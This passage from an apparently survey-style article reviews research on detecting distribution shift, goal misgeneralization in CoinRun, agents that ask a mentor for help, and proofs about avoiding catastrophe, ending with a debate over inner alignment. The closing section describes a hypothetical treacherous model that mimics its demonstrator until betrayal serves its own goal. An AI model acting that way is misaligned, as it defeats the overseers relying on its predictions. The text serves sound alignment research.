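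This reply is incompatible with the claim that epistemic uncertainty detects everything new. It also depends on the ensemble representing the remaining uncertainty, which it doesn't do if all its members happen to follow colour.

### Detecting failure in robot policies

Recent work on robots often tries to detect failure directly. The policies in this work are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that these models handle many tasks but remain sensitive to differences between training and use.

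*FailureSpot* (2026) computes a failure score at every moment and tests it on tasks that the detector has not seen. The experiments cover three policies, each of which controls the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper, seven quantities in all. The researchers mark when each failure begins and when the robot recovers, if it goes on to complete the task. This lets them check whether an alarm comes at the right moment, whereas a novelty test labels every step in the altered environment as new.

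The tests measure balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for failing and normal moments. If a robot is failing 10% of the time, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. The tests also compare the time of the alarm with the time the failure began.

The threshold again comes from conformal prediction, but the calibration set consists of successful runs. The threshold varies over the course of a run because normal scores do too. With 99 successful runs and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, for example, the researchers could set the threshold so that 95 of the runs never cross it. A new successful run would then have at most a 5% chance of crossing it. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. The limit holds only if the new run resembles the calibration runs, which come from familiar tasks, so it is not guaranteed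 for the unseen tasks in the test.

*FailureSpot* discusses a method that measures disagreement without an ensemble. The policy plans several movements ahead and replans before finishing them, so consecutive plans overlap. If the old plan moves the hand left at a given moment and the new plan moves it right, the policy has become inconsistent. The method needs no extra training or labels. It could detect a robot's hesitation over which cup to pick up, but it would miss a robot that steadily carries the wrong cup to the table, because that robot's plans would be consistent.

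## Asking an expert for help when the goal or the level has changed

A person could redirect a robot that is carrying the wrong cup, but getting the robot to ask for help is difficult. Researchers have studied this problem in CoinRun, where moving the coin separates the goal the agent learned from the one its designers intended. Expert help improved the agent's scores, but asking for it when the agent was uncertain worked no better than asking at random moments.

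### The moved coin

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the agent starts at the left end and the coin, its only reward, is always at the right end. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. When they then put the coin at random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

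A shortage of training levels can't explain this. Cobbe and colleagues needed at most 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores, and this agent had ten times as many. But in all of this agent's levels, going right earned exactly as much reward as getting the coin, so adding more levels like these would not have helped.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* while testing a method that compares several hypotheses about the reward. Their ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, only slightly more often than a simple script that chooses at random among running right, jumping right and moving down and right. The script got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points may come only from being better at avoiding monsters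 and lava.

The level doesn't end when the agent reaches the right wall, so the agent could have turned back after missing the coin. Instead, it kept jumping against the wall with the coin in plain view behind it. This behavior shows that the agent had the wrong goal, which a user could not tell from the 59% alone.

Koch and colleagues count failures differently. If the agent dies or gets stuck on the way, they call it a failure of capability, and if it reaches the end without the coin, they call it a failure of objective. They trained further agents with the coin at a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training levels. Failures of objective became less common as this share rose. Even 2% helped a great deal in this game, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a few levels that distinguish between the goals may not be enough.

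Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position only slightly. When its position in training varied within the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to fetch coins anywhere in the level. Varying the training levels is therefore a simple remedy if the designers know which feature to vary. An agent that can ask for help might also cope with changes they didn't foresee.

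### Different proxies for the policy and the value function

The 2022 version of the paper also examines the agent's value function. It compares the function's predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. Predicted value was much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

When the agent was able to pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, even though its value function gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned "move right", while the value function had learned something closer to "be at the wall".

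An agent that has just missed the coin and reached the wall is in a state to which its value function assigns a very high value, so a value-based alarm triggered by low expected return would not go off. An alarm based on the policy would depend on whether the agent was unsure how to move, which is separate from whether it had missed the coin.

### A weak agent and an expert

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could avoid goal misgeneralization by asking for help. They used PPO to train a "weak" agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and an "expert" agent on levels with moved coins. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. At each step it either chose its own action or had the expert choose one for that step. Getting the coin earned 10 points and any other outcome earned 0.

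They based five scores on the weak agent's action probabilities. A policy network first computes a raw number for each action, called a logit, and then converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The agent asks when one of these values is too low:

- the highest probability of any action
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action the agent has just drawn
- the logit of that action

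The fifth score is entropy, and the agent asks when it is too high.

Logits contain some information that probabilities lose. In this made-up example with two actions, only the highest logit differs between the states:

| State | Logits | Probabilities | Highest logit | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 2 | 88% and 12% | 4 | 0.53 |
| B | 1 and −1 | 88% and 12% | 1 | 0.53 |

The two scores for the drawn action also depend on chance. In state A the agent draws the less likely action 12% of the time, and it might then ask for help even though the situation is not unusual.

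To set the thresholds, Trinh and colleagues recorded each score at every step of the weak agent's runs on the training levels and took percentiles of these values. If the threshold is the 20th percentile of the highest probability, for example, the agent asks for help whenever its highest probability is lower than it was on 80% of those steps.

At every threshold the researchers set, the agent asked for help in the new levels about as often as the training percentile predicted. With the threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, it asked on close to 20% of steps. This suggests that the action scores are a poor way to detect the change, since the agent would have asked more often if moving the coin had made it less certain overall.

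### Asking at the wall

Help improved the agent's results with all five scores, even when the agent asked very rarely, and the scores did not differ significantly. But the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin in the middle of the level.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may recognize at the wall that the coin is missing and the level isn't ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the agent had little practice standing beside the wall with nothing to collect, because in training, reaching the end meant getting the coin, which finished the level. It therefore hadn't learned what to do there. Passing a coin in the middle of a level was also new, but the agent could still follow its learned behavior of going right.

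The expert's help may also be less useful at the wall, because it lasts for only one step. If the expert moves the agent one step to the left, the view becomes more familiar, so the agent becomes confident again and moves back to the right. ExpGen randomizes the length of exploration to avoid a similar loop. Trinh and colleagues list longer periods of help as future work, partly because a person can't realistically take control for one step at a time.

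### Deep SVDD

Since the action scores missed the coin, the researchers tried to detect unusual observations instead. They used Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network f to map familiar inputs to points close to a fixed centre c. Training reduces the average squared distance

(1/n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖²

over n familiar inputs, and the distance of a new input from the centre is its anomaly score. If the method works, familiar inputs end up inside a small ball and unfamiliar ones outside it.

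Trinh and colleagues trained one version on the images from the weak agent's training levels and another on the agent's features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its policy network. Both versions did better than the action scores, though the image version only barely. They suggest the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out against changes in the background, the ground and the monsters.

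A moved coin is also hard for Deep SVDD to detect in principle, because the agent has seen many coins and many platforms, and only the combination is new. Deep SVDD is trained to give all familiar images similar representations, which doesn't require it to encode whether a coin is next to a wall.

### The random baseline

In the most damaging comparison, an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat all five action scores and did about as well as Deep SVDD. The version of Deep SVDD that used the agent's features came closest to random requests, and it also asked throughout the level. The researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

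| How the agent chose when to ask | Result compared with random requests | When it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Action scores | Clearly worse | Mostly at the far wall |
| Deep SVDD on features | About equal | Throughout the level, with no link to the coin |
| Random | | Throughout the level |

Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because more of them come early, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. A made-up run shows how much this could matter. Suppose the agent reaches the wall after 100 steps and stays there until a 1,000-step time limit, with 100 requests to use:

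| | Requests on the way | Requests at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% of steps | about 10 | about 90 |
| Score that rises only at the wall | 0 | 100 |

Both agents ask on 10% of steps, mostly at the wall because they spend most of the run there. But the agent that asks at random has a 65% chance of calling the expert at least once in ten steps near the coin, while the other agent never asks there.

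Comparing methods by the percentage of steps on which they ask for help also hides differences in the expert's workload. An agent that asks on 20% of steps makes 200 requests in a failed run of 1,000 steps but only 20 in a successful run of 100. A method that gets the coin early can therefore use far less of the expert's time at the same percentage.

Any claim that an uncertainty score helps an agent ask at the right time needs a comparison with asking at random. Without it, the improvement from the action scores would have looked like evidence that the agent could recognize unfamiliar situations. The improvement came from the expert's help, which the agent used less effectively when it followed the scores than when it asked at random.

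### Do the agent's features contain the coin?

To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers used PPO to train two diagnostic policies on the test levels themselves. At each step, a diagnostic policy decides whether the weak agent or the expert acts. One policy takes the game's images as input, and the other takes the weak agent's features. Neither is practical, since a real agent wouldn't have the test levels to train on.

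Both did far better than every other method, including random requests, and even better than the expert alone. So random requests are far from the best possible strategy. The two policies also asked at different moments:

| Input to the diagnostic policy | Asks with the coin in view | Asks without the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| The weak agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

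The policy trained on images asked for help only when it could see the coin. The one trained on features tended to ask near ledges, where the expert would decide whether to jump and how far. Coins often lay on ledges, so this strategy worked without detecting the coin. Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin, because information about it made no difference to the reward during PPO training. If so, no score computed from those features could depend on whether the coin was in view.

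The inference is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A policy can fail to use information in its input. The weak agent received images with clearly visible coins and still learned to go right. Similarly, a diagnostic policy that earns a high score by asking for help at ledges may never learn to use a faint signal about the coin.

The percentages are also puzzling. If coins often lie on ledges and the policy asks for help near ledges, it should ask more often when a coin is in view, but it asked less than half as often. The features evidently differed between views with and without a coin, and the cause might have been the terrain, the stage of the level, or the coin itself.

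Work by Langosco and colleagues slightly supports the second possibility. They computed attribution maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects an output, for their own agent's value function. The end wall usually had the most influence, but the maps occasionally marked the coin too. That agent's policy and value function share the layers that process the image, so any information about the coin that reaches the value function must pass through them. However, the policy's later layers could still discard that information, and the average value predictions did not depend on the coin.

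A more direct test would train a simple classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is in view, using pairs of images that differ only in the coin. If the classifier failed, the case that the features lack this information would be much stronger, which would call for richer features. If it succeeded, the features would contain the information but the scores would not reflect it, so the agent would need a better way to compute scores from the features.

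All of these scores also come from a single policy, so the experiment doesn't test disagreement within an ensemble. Several agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels might all run past the coin and disagree only at the wall, and so ask for help just as late. Disagreement would lead them to ask earlier only if at least some of them turned towards the coin.

### YRC-Bench: harder levels with the same goal

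One game with one kind of change is a narrow basis for judging these methods. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark for deciding when an agent should hand over control, where YRC stands for "yield and request control". The agent never works with the expert during training, so it has to choose a strategy before it encounters either the expert or the new environment.

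The first version, by Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compares 23 methods in 19 environments:

| Environments | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 MiniGrid navigation tasks | Small grids | Larger grids |
| 11 Procgen games | Easy levels | Hard levels |
| 5 CLIPort robot tasks | Familiar shapes and colours | New shapes and colours |

CoinRun is among the Procgen games, but here the agent moves from easy levels to hard ones and the coin stays in its usual place. The benchmark mainly tests whether an agent asks for help when it lacks the skill to continue, rather than when it is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, as in the moved-coin test. The experts are PPO agents trained on the hard version of each task, except in the robot tasks, where they are hand-written programs.

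Unlike Trinh and colleagues, the benchmark puts a price on help. Each step that the expert controls costs

α · (the expert's average return per episode / its average number of steps)

where α lies between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps on average, a step of help costs 0.1 points at α = 1 and 0.05 points at α = 0.5. Suppose an agent earns 6 points alone and 9 points with 40 steps of help. After costs, it keeps 7 points at α = 0.5, so asking was worthwhile. At α = 1 it keeps only 5, and it would have done better alone. At the full price, an agent that always hands over control ends up with about zero.

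Users will value the expert's time differently, so the benchmark measures the return at six penalties for using the expert and scores each method by the area under the resulting curve.

### Choosing a threshold without the expert

Every method has a setting that someone must choose, such as a threshold or the probability of a random request. Trinh and colleagues avoided the choice by plotting results for all thresholds, but a real agent needs a single threshold. The benchmark doesn't allow anyone to choose the setting by trying several values on the new levels with the expert.

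Danesh and colleagues simulate the situation with what they have. They train a deliberately weakened agent, for example by halving its training, and put it in the training levels. The ordinary agent is good at those levels, so it can play the expert:

| | In the simulation | In the real test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that may ask | Weakened agent | Ordinary agent |
| Expert | Ordinary agent | Real expert |
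| Levels | Training levels | New levels |

They try each setting in the simulation and keep the one with the best result. For example, the candidate thresholds for the action scores are every tenth percentile of the scores that the weakened agent produces in training levels.

The simulation is useful only if the weakened agent performs about as badly as the ordinary agent will on new levels. The researchers therefore required the weakened agent's return to be at most half of the ordinary agent's return on training levels and at most five times its return on new levels. If the ordinary agent earns 8 points on training levels and 3 on new ones, the weakened agent can earn no more than 4. Checking the second limit requires a rough estimate of the ordinary agent's return on new levels, which a user may not have.

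An uncertainty threshold that works for a half-trained agent could be useless for a fully trained agent with the wrong goal. The half-trained agent fails because it hasn't yet learned the game, and it may show high uncertainty, whereas the agent with the wrong goal may be confident.

### No method wins consistently

Methods that used the simulation to choose their settings scored best in 14 of the 19 environments. In the other five, the best choice was a rule that needed no tuning: always let the expert act, never ask, or toss a fair coin at each step. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in the simulation, was among the stronger methods and beat more sophisticated ones in several environments.

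This makes it less likely that the random rule's result in CoinRun came only from moving the coin, though the reasons for the two results may differ. In the moved-coin levels, agents that relied on action scores asked for help too late. In the benchmark, having the expert take the right share of steps may matter more than choosing the exact moments, and a random rule sets that share directly.

Action scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly Procgen games and robot tasks. Trinh and colleagues, however, found that Deep SVDD did better in CoinRun. Danesh and colleagues suggest that action scores are often enough when the change mainly affects what the agent has to do rather than how the environment looks.

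The comparison may be unfair to Deep SVDD because the researchers left its training settings at the software's defaults. Their appendix also describes the agent as asking for help when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would mean asking in familiar situations. In the main text, the agent asks when the score is above the threshold, so the appendix description may be an error. If the experiments did follow the appendix, they would provide little evidence about Deep SVDD.

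Using uncertainty scores to decide when to ask for help clearly worked in some environments. In DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, asking when the highest logit was low did as well as a policy trained directly on the test levels. In Climber, there was no statistically significant difference between using action scores and using such policies. The agent handled difficult but familiar obstacles itself and let the expert take over at gaps unlike any in its training. Uncertainty scores can therefore be used to choose when to ask for help if the agent lacks a skill.

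### Where the methods fall short

The policies trained on the test levels are an upper reference point, like the two diagnostic policies in the moved-coin experiment, and show what limits the other methods. Choosing settings on the real test levels instead of in the simulation made little difference in most environments; the main exceptions were Boss Fight and CoinRun. Allowing the full range of strategies PPO can learn substantially improved results in 10 of the 19 environments.

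The limitation therefore comes mostly from using a threshold, which treats equally uncertain situations alike. Suppose an agent is equally unsure at a fork where both routes are safe and at a jump it can't make. With a threshold on its uncertainty, it will ask for help at both places or at neither, while a trained policy can learn to ask only at the jump.

The finding that the simulation works well excludes environments where the researchers could not build a suitable weakened agent. They report that the simulation performed poorly in many of those. CoinRun is also an exception, even when the goal stays the same.

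In the robot tasks, no practical method came close to even the worst policy trained on the test tasks. The smallest gap was in a packing task, where that policy scored 0.83 and the best practical methods scored 0.73.

Among the policies trained on the test levels, those whose inputs included the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's features or action probabilities in 15 of the 19 environments. The advantage was large in Procgen and the robot tasks and small in MiniGrid, where the observations are simple and the features already contain most of what matters. This fits the suspicion that agents trained to act alone don't keep the information they need to decide when to ask. But the comparison, like the diagnostic policies in the moved-coin experiment, shows only which inputs are easier to learn from, so the features may still contain that information.

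### Learning when to ask

Newer methods do better than chance in some settings, mostly because they learn from examples of when help is useful. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a detector for robot policies on steps that carry labels for whether the robot needed help. These are its results on familiar tasks, compared with a threshold on entropy:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
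| Trained detector | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Entropy threshold | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

Precision is the share of the robot's requests for help that were necessary, and recall is the share of steps needing help on which it asked.

The published figures imply that the robot needed help on about 27% of steps and that, using the entropy rule, it asked for help on about 69%. A robot that asked at random on 69% of steps would have a precision of about 0.27, a recall of 0.69 and an F1 score of 0.39. The entropy rule is therefore only a little better than chance, while the trained detector is much better. However, the detector depends on detailed labels, and its recall fell to 0.19 with weaker supervision.

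An agent can also ask questions to find out what the task is, rather than which action to take next. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) compares random questions with ones chosen by BALD, a rule that picks the question expected to be most informative. BALD measures this by mutual information, the same quantity used to measure disagreement in ensembles, so it favours questions for which the agent's hypotheses about the task confidently predict different answers.

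On tasks very different from those in training, the chosen questions identified the task faster and more accurately than random ones. There was little difference on tasks close to the training tasks. This is desirable because careful questions matter most when the task has changed a lot. However, the experiments measured the error in the agent's estimate of the task. The method can also choose well only among hypotheses the agent already has, so an agent whose hypotheses were all versions of "go right" would have no reason to ask about the coin.

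*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language model agents to decide when to ask a person about an ambiguous task. Its main measure, Ask-F1, is higher when an agent asks about real ambiguities and avoids needless questions. During training, the agent receives a reward or a penalty after each question. This training improved the agents' questions, and task completion rose along with question quality. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task.

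The benchmark's designers point out that ordinary training doesn't penalize an agent "for confidently solving the wrong problem", which describes the CoinRun failure well. Their remedy requires training tasks with known ambiguities. In CoinRun, those would be levels with moved coins, but training on a few of them largely teaches the agent to fetch the coin without help. Learning to ask is more useful if the skill transfers to ambiguities absent from the training tasks.

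## Guarantees for agents that ask a mentor when unsure

In the CoinRun levels with moved coins, agents that asked for help when uncertain did worse than agents that asked at random. Yet researchers have proved that asking when unsure can keep an agent almost as safe as the expert it asks, called the mentor. The proofs assume either that the agent can always tell how far a situation is from the ones it knows, or that one of its hypotheses is correct.

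The agents in these theorems learn while they act and never get a second attempt. They can't rely on trial and error, because an untried action might be the best one available or might do permanent damage.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure success by the chance of getting through T steps without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows what to do. Let μ(x, y) be the chance that action y avoids a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product

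μ(x₁, y₁) · μ(x₂, y₂) · … · μ(x_T, y_T)

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's on the same inputs. A regret of 0.01 means the agent is one percentage point less likely to survive than the mentor.

Most learning theory adds up payoffs and requires only that the average loss per step approach zero. That is too weak here, because an agent with a 0.999 chance of surviving each step loses only 0.001 per step on average but has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The agent knows T in advance, so it can be more careful in longer runs.

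The agent never observes μ, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. It learns entirely from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to a new input, it needs an assumption called local generalization:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The mentor's action for input x is m(x). Copying the mentor's action from a similar input x′ is worse than taking m(x) by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

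This assumption is not enough by itself. For any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many sections, each with an independently chosen safe action, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are two actions, 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 requests and L = 1. A wrong action adds only a 1 in 40,000 risk on average. But the agent must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

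The remedy is to assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that isn't too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. For example, suppose each policy in the class stops when an obstacle is closer than some threshold, which varies between policies, and goes otherwise. This class has VC dimension 1, because at any single distance some policies stop and others go, but no policy goes at two metres and stops at five. The theorem also requires that the inputs not concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

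### The query rule

The agent combines a test for unfamiliar inputs with a learning algorithm called Hedge, which gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the policy class. At random moments the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently from the mentor. At other times it draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and uses it to propose an action.

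Before acting, the agent searches its stored answers for the nearest input where the mentor chose the action its policy proposes. If that input is further away than a set radius, the agent asks. Suppose the mentor has said "stop" at 2 metres and "go" at 6 metres, and the radius is 0.5 metres. At 2.3 metres, the agent can stop without asking because the nearest "stop" is only 0.3 metres away. If the policy proposes "go", the agent must ask because the nearest "go" is 3.7 metres away. The test depends on both the action and the input, whereas Deep SVDD scores only the input.

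Hedge limits the number of mistakes and the radius limits the cost of each one. For inputs with n dimensions and a class with VC dimension d, the bounds grow in proportion to

regret: (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

requests: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ)

where D is the largest distance between any two inputs, and σ is smaller the more the inputs may concentrate.

With one dimension, a million steps, and all constants and logarithms set to 1, the radius is 0.0001. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, so its regret is about 1%. It asks the mentor on about 10% of steps.

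The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so matching a mentor that would probably cause a catastrophe does not make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a nearly safe mentor.

### Adding reward, and the cost of dimension

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an MDP that never resets, where the agent also has to earn reward.

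The new definition of regret compares the total reward the agent earns on its own path with the total the mentor would earn on a separate path from the same start. Some earlier definitions compared the two only in the states the agent reached, so an agent stuck in a permanently bad state would count as successful, because nobody could do better from there. Under the new definition, if the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 forever and the agent reaches one that gives 0 forever, the agent's regret grows with every step.

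The proof shows that any algorithm with small enough total regret in the catastrophe problem also does well in the MDP. A bad transition can lose the agent at most the reward of the remaining steps, so the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem. Local generalization now requires that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state lead to nearly the same distribution over next states.

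Regret and requests both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). As a share of T they do shrink, but very slowly when n is large. With constants and logarithms again set to 1, these are the run lengths at which the agent asks on 1% of steps and loses an average of 1% of the maximum reward:

| Dimensions | Growth of regret and requests | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁸ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10¹² |
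| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10⁴⁴ |

This happens because the agent has to cover the space of situations with mentor answers. With answers spaced 0.1 apart, covering a unit interval takes about 10 answers, while covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes about 10 billion. A Procgen image has 12,288 numbers, so treating each as a dimension would be hopeless. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and suggest that an initial dataset could considerably reduce the number of requests.

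They also acknowledge that measuring distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect OOD detector, which nobody has. In CoinRun, for example, two images that differ only in the coin's position are close in pixel distance, yet the mentor may jump in one and run in the other. An agent using pixel distance would treat the new image as familiar and not ask. The theorem holds if another representation puts the images far apart, but the agent must then be able to measure distance in that representation.

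A mentor may also be unavailable. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that can abstain from unfamiliar decisions instead of asking. The agent can still achieve sublinear regret when its inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, though the bound again depends exponentially on the dimension. If every input is far from the familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to explore, and sublinear regret cannot be guaranteed.

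### Pessimism about unrefuted worlds

The Bayesian approach replaces the distance measure with a set of possible world models. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a prior probability to each model in a countable set and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The agent selects the most probable models, adding them in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose worst expected return across the selected models is highest.

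The agent decides whether to ask by drawing one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It asks when the modeled mentor's performance in that world would exceed the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin. It also asks when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

If the true world and the true mentor are among the models, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and its probability of asking approaches zero. The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. The chance that the agent ever causes such an event E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

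(1 − β) / w_E

where w_E is the prior probability of a world that behaves exactly like the real one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation can refute that model before E happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking it seriously and avoids any action that would bring about E.

The designers have to choose β, but they don't have to describe the catastrophe or even think of it. If w_E is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. The same argument applies to harmless or useful events that have never happened, so strong pessimism discourages those too. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and exact computation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

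*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) shows how often a related agent with several mentors can fall short of the best one. The agent defers to a mentor when its estimate of the best achievable value falls to −1 or below, and also at random moments. It is competitive with the best mentor from all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. When T is one million, the exceptions are about 1% of the steps.

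### The lowest probability that any model gives

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that, instead of maximizing reward, imitates a demonstrator, who plays the mentor's role. The agent keeps the most probable models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to act.

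| | Action A | Action B | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If both models gave 50% to each action, the imitator would do the same and never ask, so randomness in the demonstrator alone doesn't trigger requests. If a third model gave B 100%, the lowest probability for A would fall to zero and the agent would ask 90% of the time. LEEP's link function uses the highest probability instead of the lowest.

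Because the true demonstrator is one of the models, the agent never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking for help adds to this probability, because the demonstrator may choose the same action when asked. If Model 2 is correct, A happens with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, which is 1.3 times the demonstrator's 0.6. In general, if the agent asks with probability q, an action's probability is at most 1 + q times the demonstrator's, so an action that the demonstrator would never take stays at zero.

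These factors compound over many steps, so the proof also has to limit the requests. The agent keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. Let w be the prior probability of the true demonstrator and |A| the number of actions. Then

chance that the true demonstrator always stays among the kept models ≥ 1 − α/w

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

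The second line implies that the probability that the imitator asks for help approaches zero. As long as the imitator keeps the true model in its set, its own action probabilities also approach the demonstrator's.

A further theorem covers whole sequences of events. If the environment responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it, an event that is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the truth stays among the kept models with at least 99% probability, but the other numerical bounds are very weak. The sum of the cubed request probabilities may reach 4.8 quadrillion, which would allow a request at every step for longer than any realistic run. Over 100 steps, the bound on an event's probability under the imitator falls below 1 only if its probability under the demonstrator has more than a million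 zeros after the decimal point.

In the paper's toy example, the imitator does far better than the bound. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four features, such as a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or about half a million, possible demonstrators. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which needed a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs. If all the models start out equally probable, the theorem's limit on the sum is about 10⁵⁰.

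Cohen and colleagues consider it a main weakness that the true demonstrator must be among the models, since a computational model of a person will never be exact. In the example with two models, suppose the real demonstrator chooses A only 20% of the time. The imitator would still choose A without asking 60% of the time. If every model gave A a 90% probability, the imitator would never ask.

### The debate over inner alignment

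In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, Cohen presented the imitation result as an answer to the wider problem of inner alignment, which means ensuring that a model selected by training pursues the goal its designers trained it for. The fear is that training will select a treacherous model, which predicts the demonstrator perfectly until a false prediction would serve its own goal.

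The minimum rule is meant to stop the treacherous model when it proposes an action that the demonstrator would never take. The true model gives that action zero probability, so the agent asks the demonstrator instead. The answer is then evidence against the treacherous model.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that this could take too many requests. In his example, there are N models of the demonstrator, only one of them correct, and N decisions. On one unknown decision, all the bad models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad model predicts something other than the right action. The agent can't distinguish the dangerous decision from the rest, so it has to ask every time. With a million models, it makes a million requests, whereas 20 would be enough if each answer ruled out half of the remaining models.

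Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad and that the proved bound is worse. But he considered the example unrealistic early in learning, when most wrong models make ordinary errors and a single observation may eliminate half of them. Later, the important factor is how probable the treacherous models are relative to the true one. Cohen guessed that the true model is simpler, because a treacherous model has to predict the demonstrator and also plan its betrayal. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, for example if it generates that part while running.

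Vanessa Kosoy, who had worked on similar methods, sketched a rule that needs fewer requests when the demonstrator never acts at random. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of at least δ and all the harmful models together have at most ε. With two actions, the agent acts only if the remaining models that favour one action have a total weight more than ε above that of the models that favour the other, or if no remaining model favours the other. Otherwise it asks. The harmful models then have too little weight to change the decision, and the number of requests is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is about 17. Christiano accepted the argument but thought that ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

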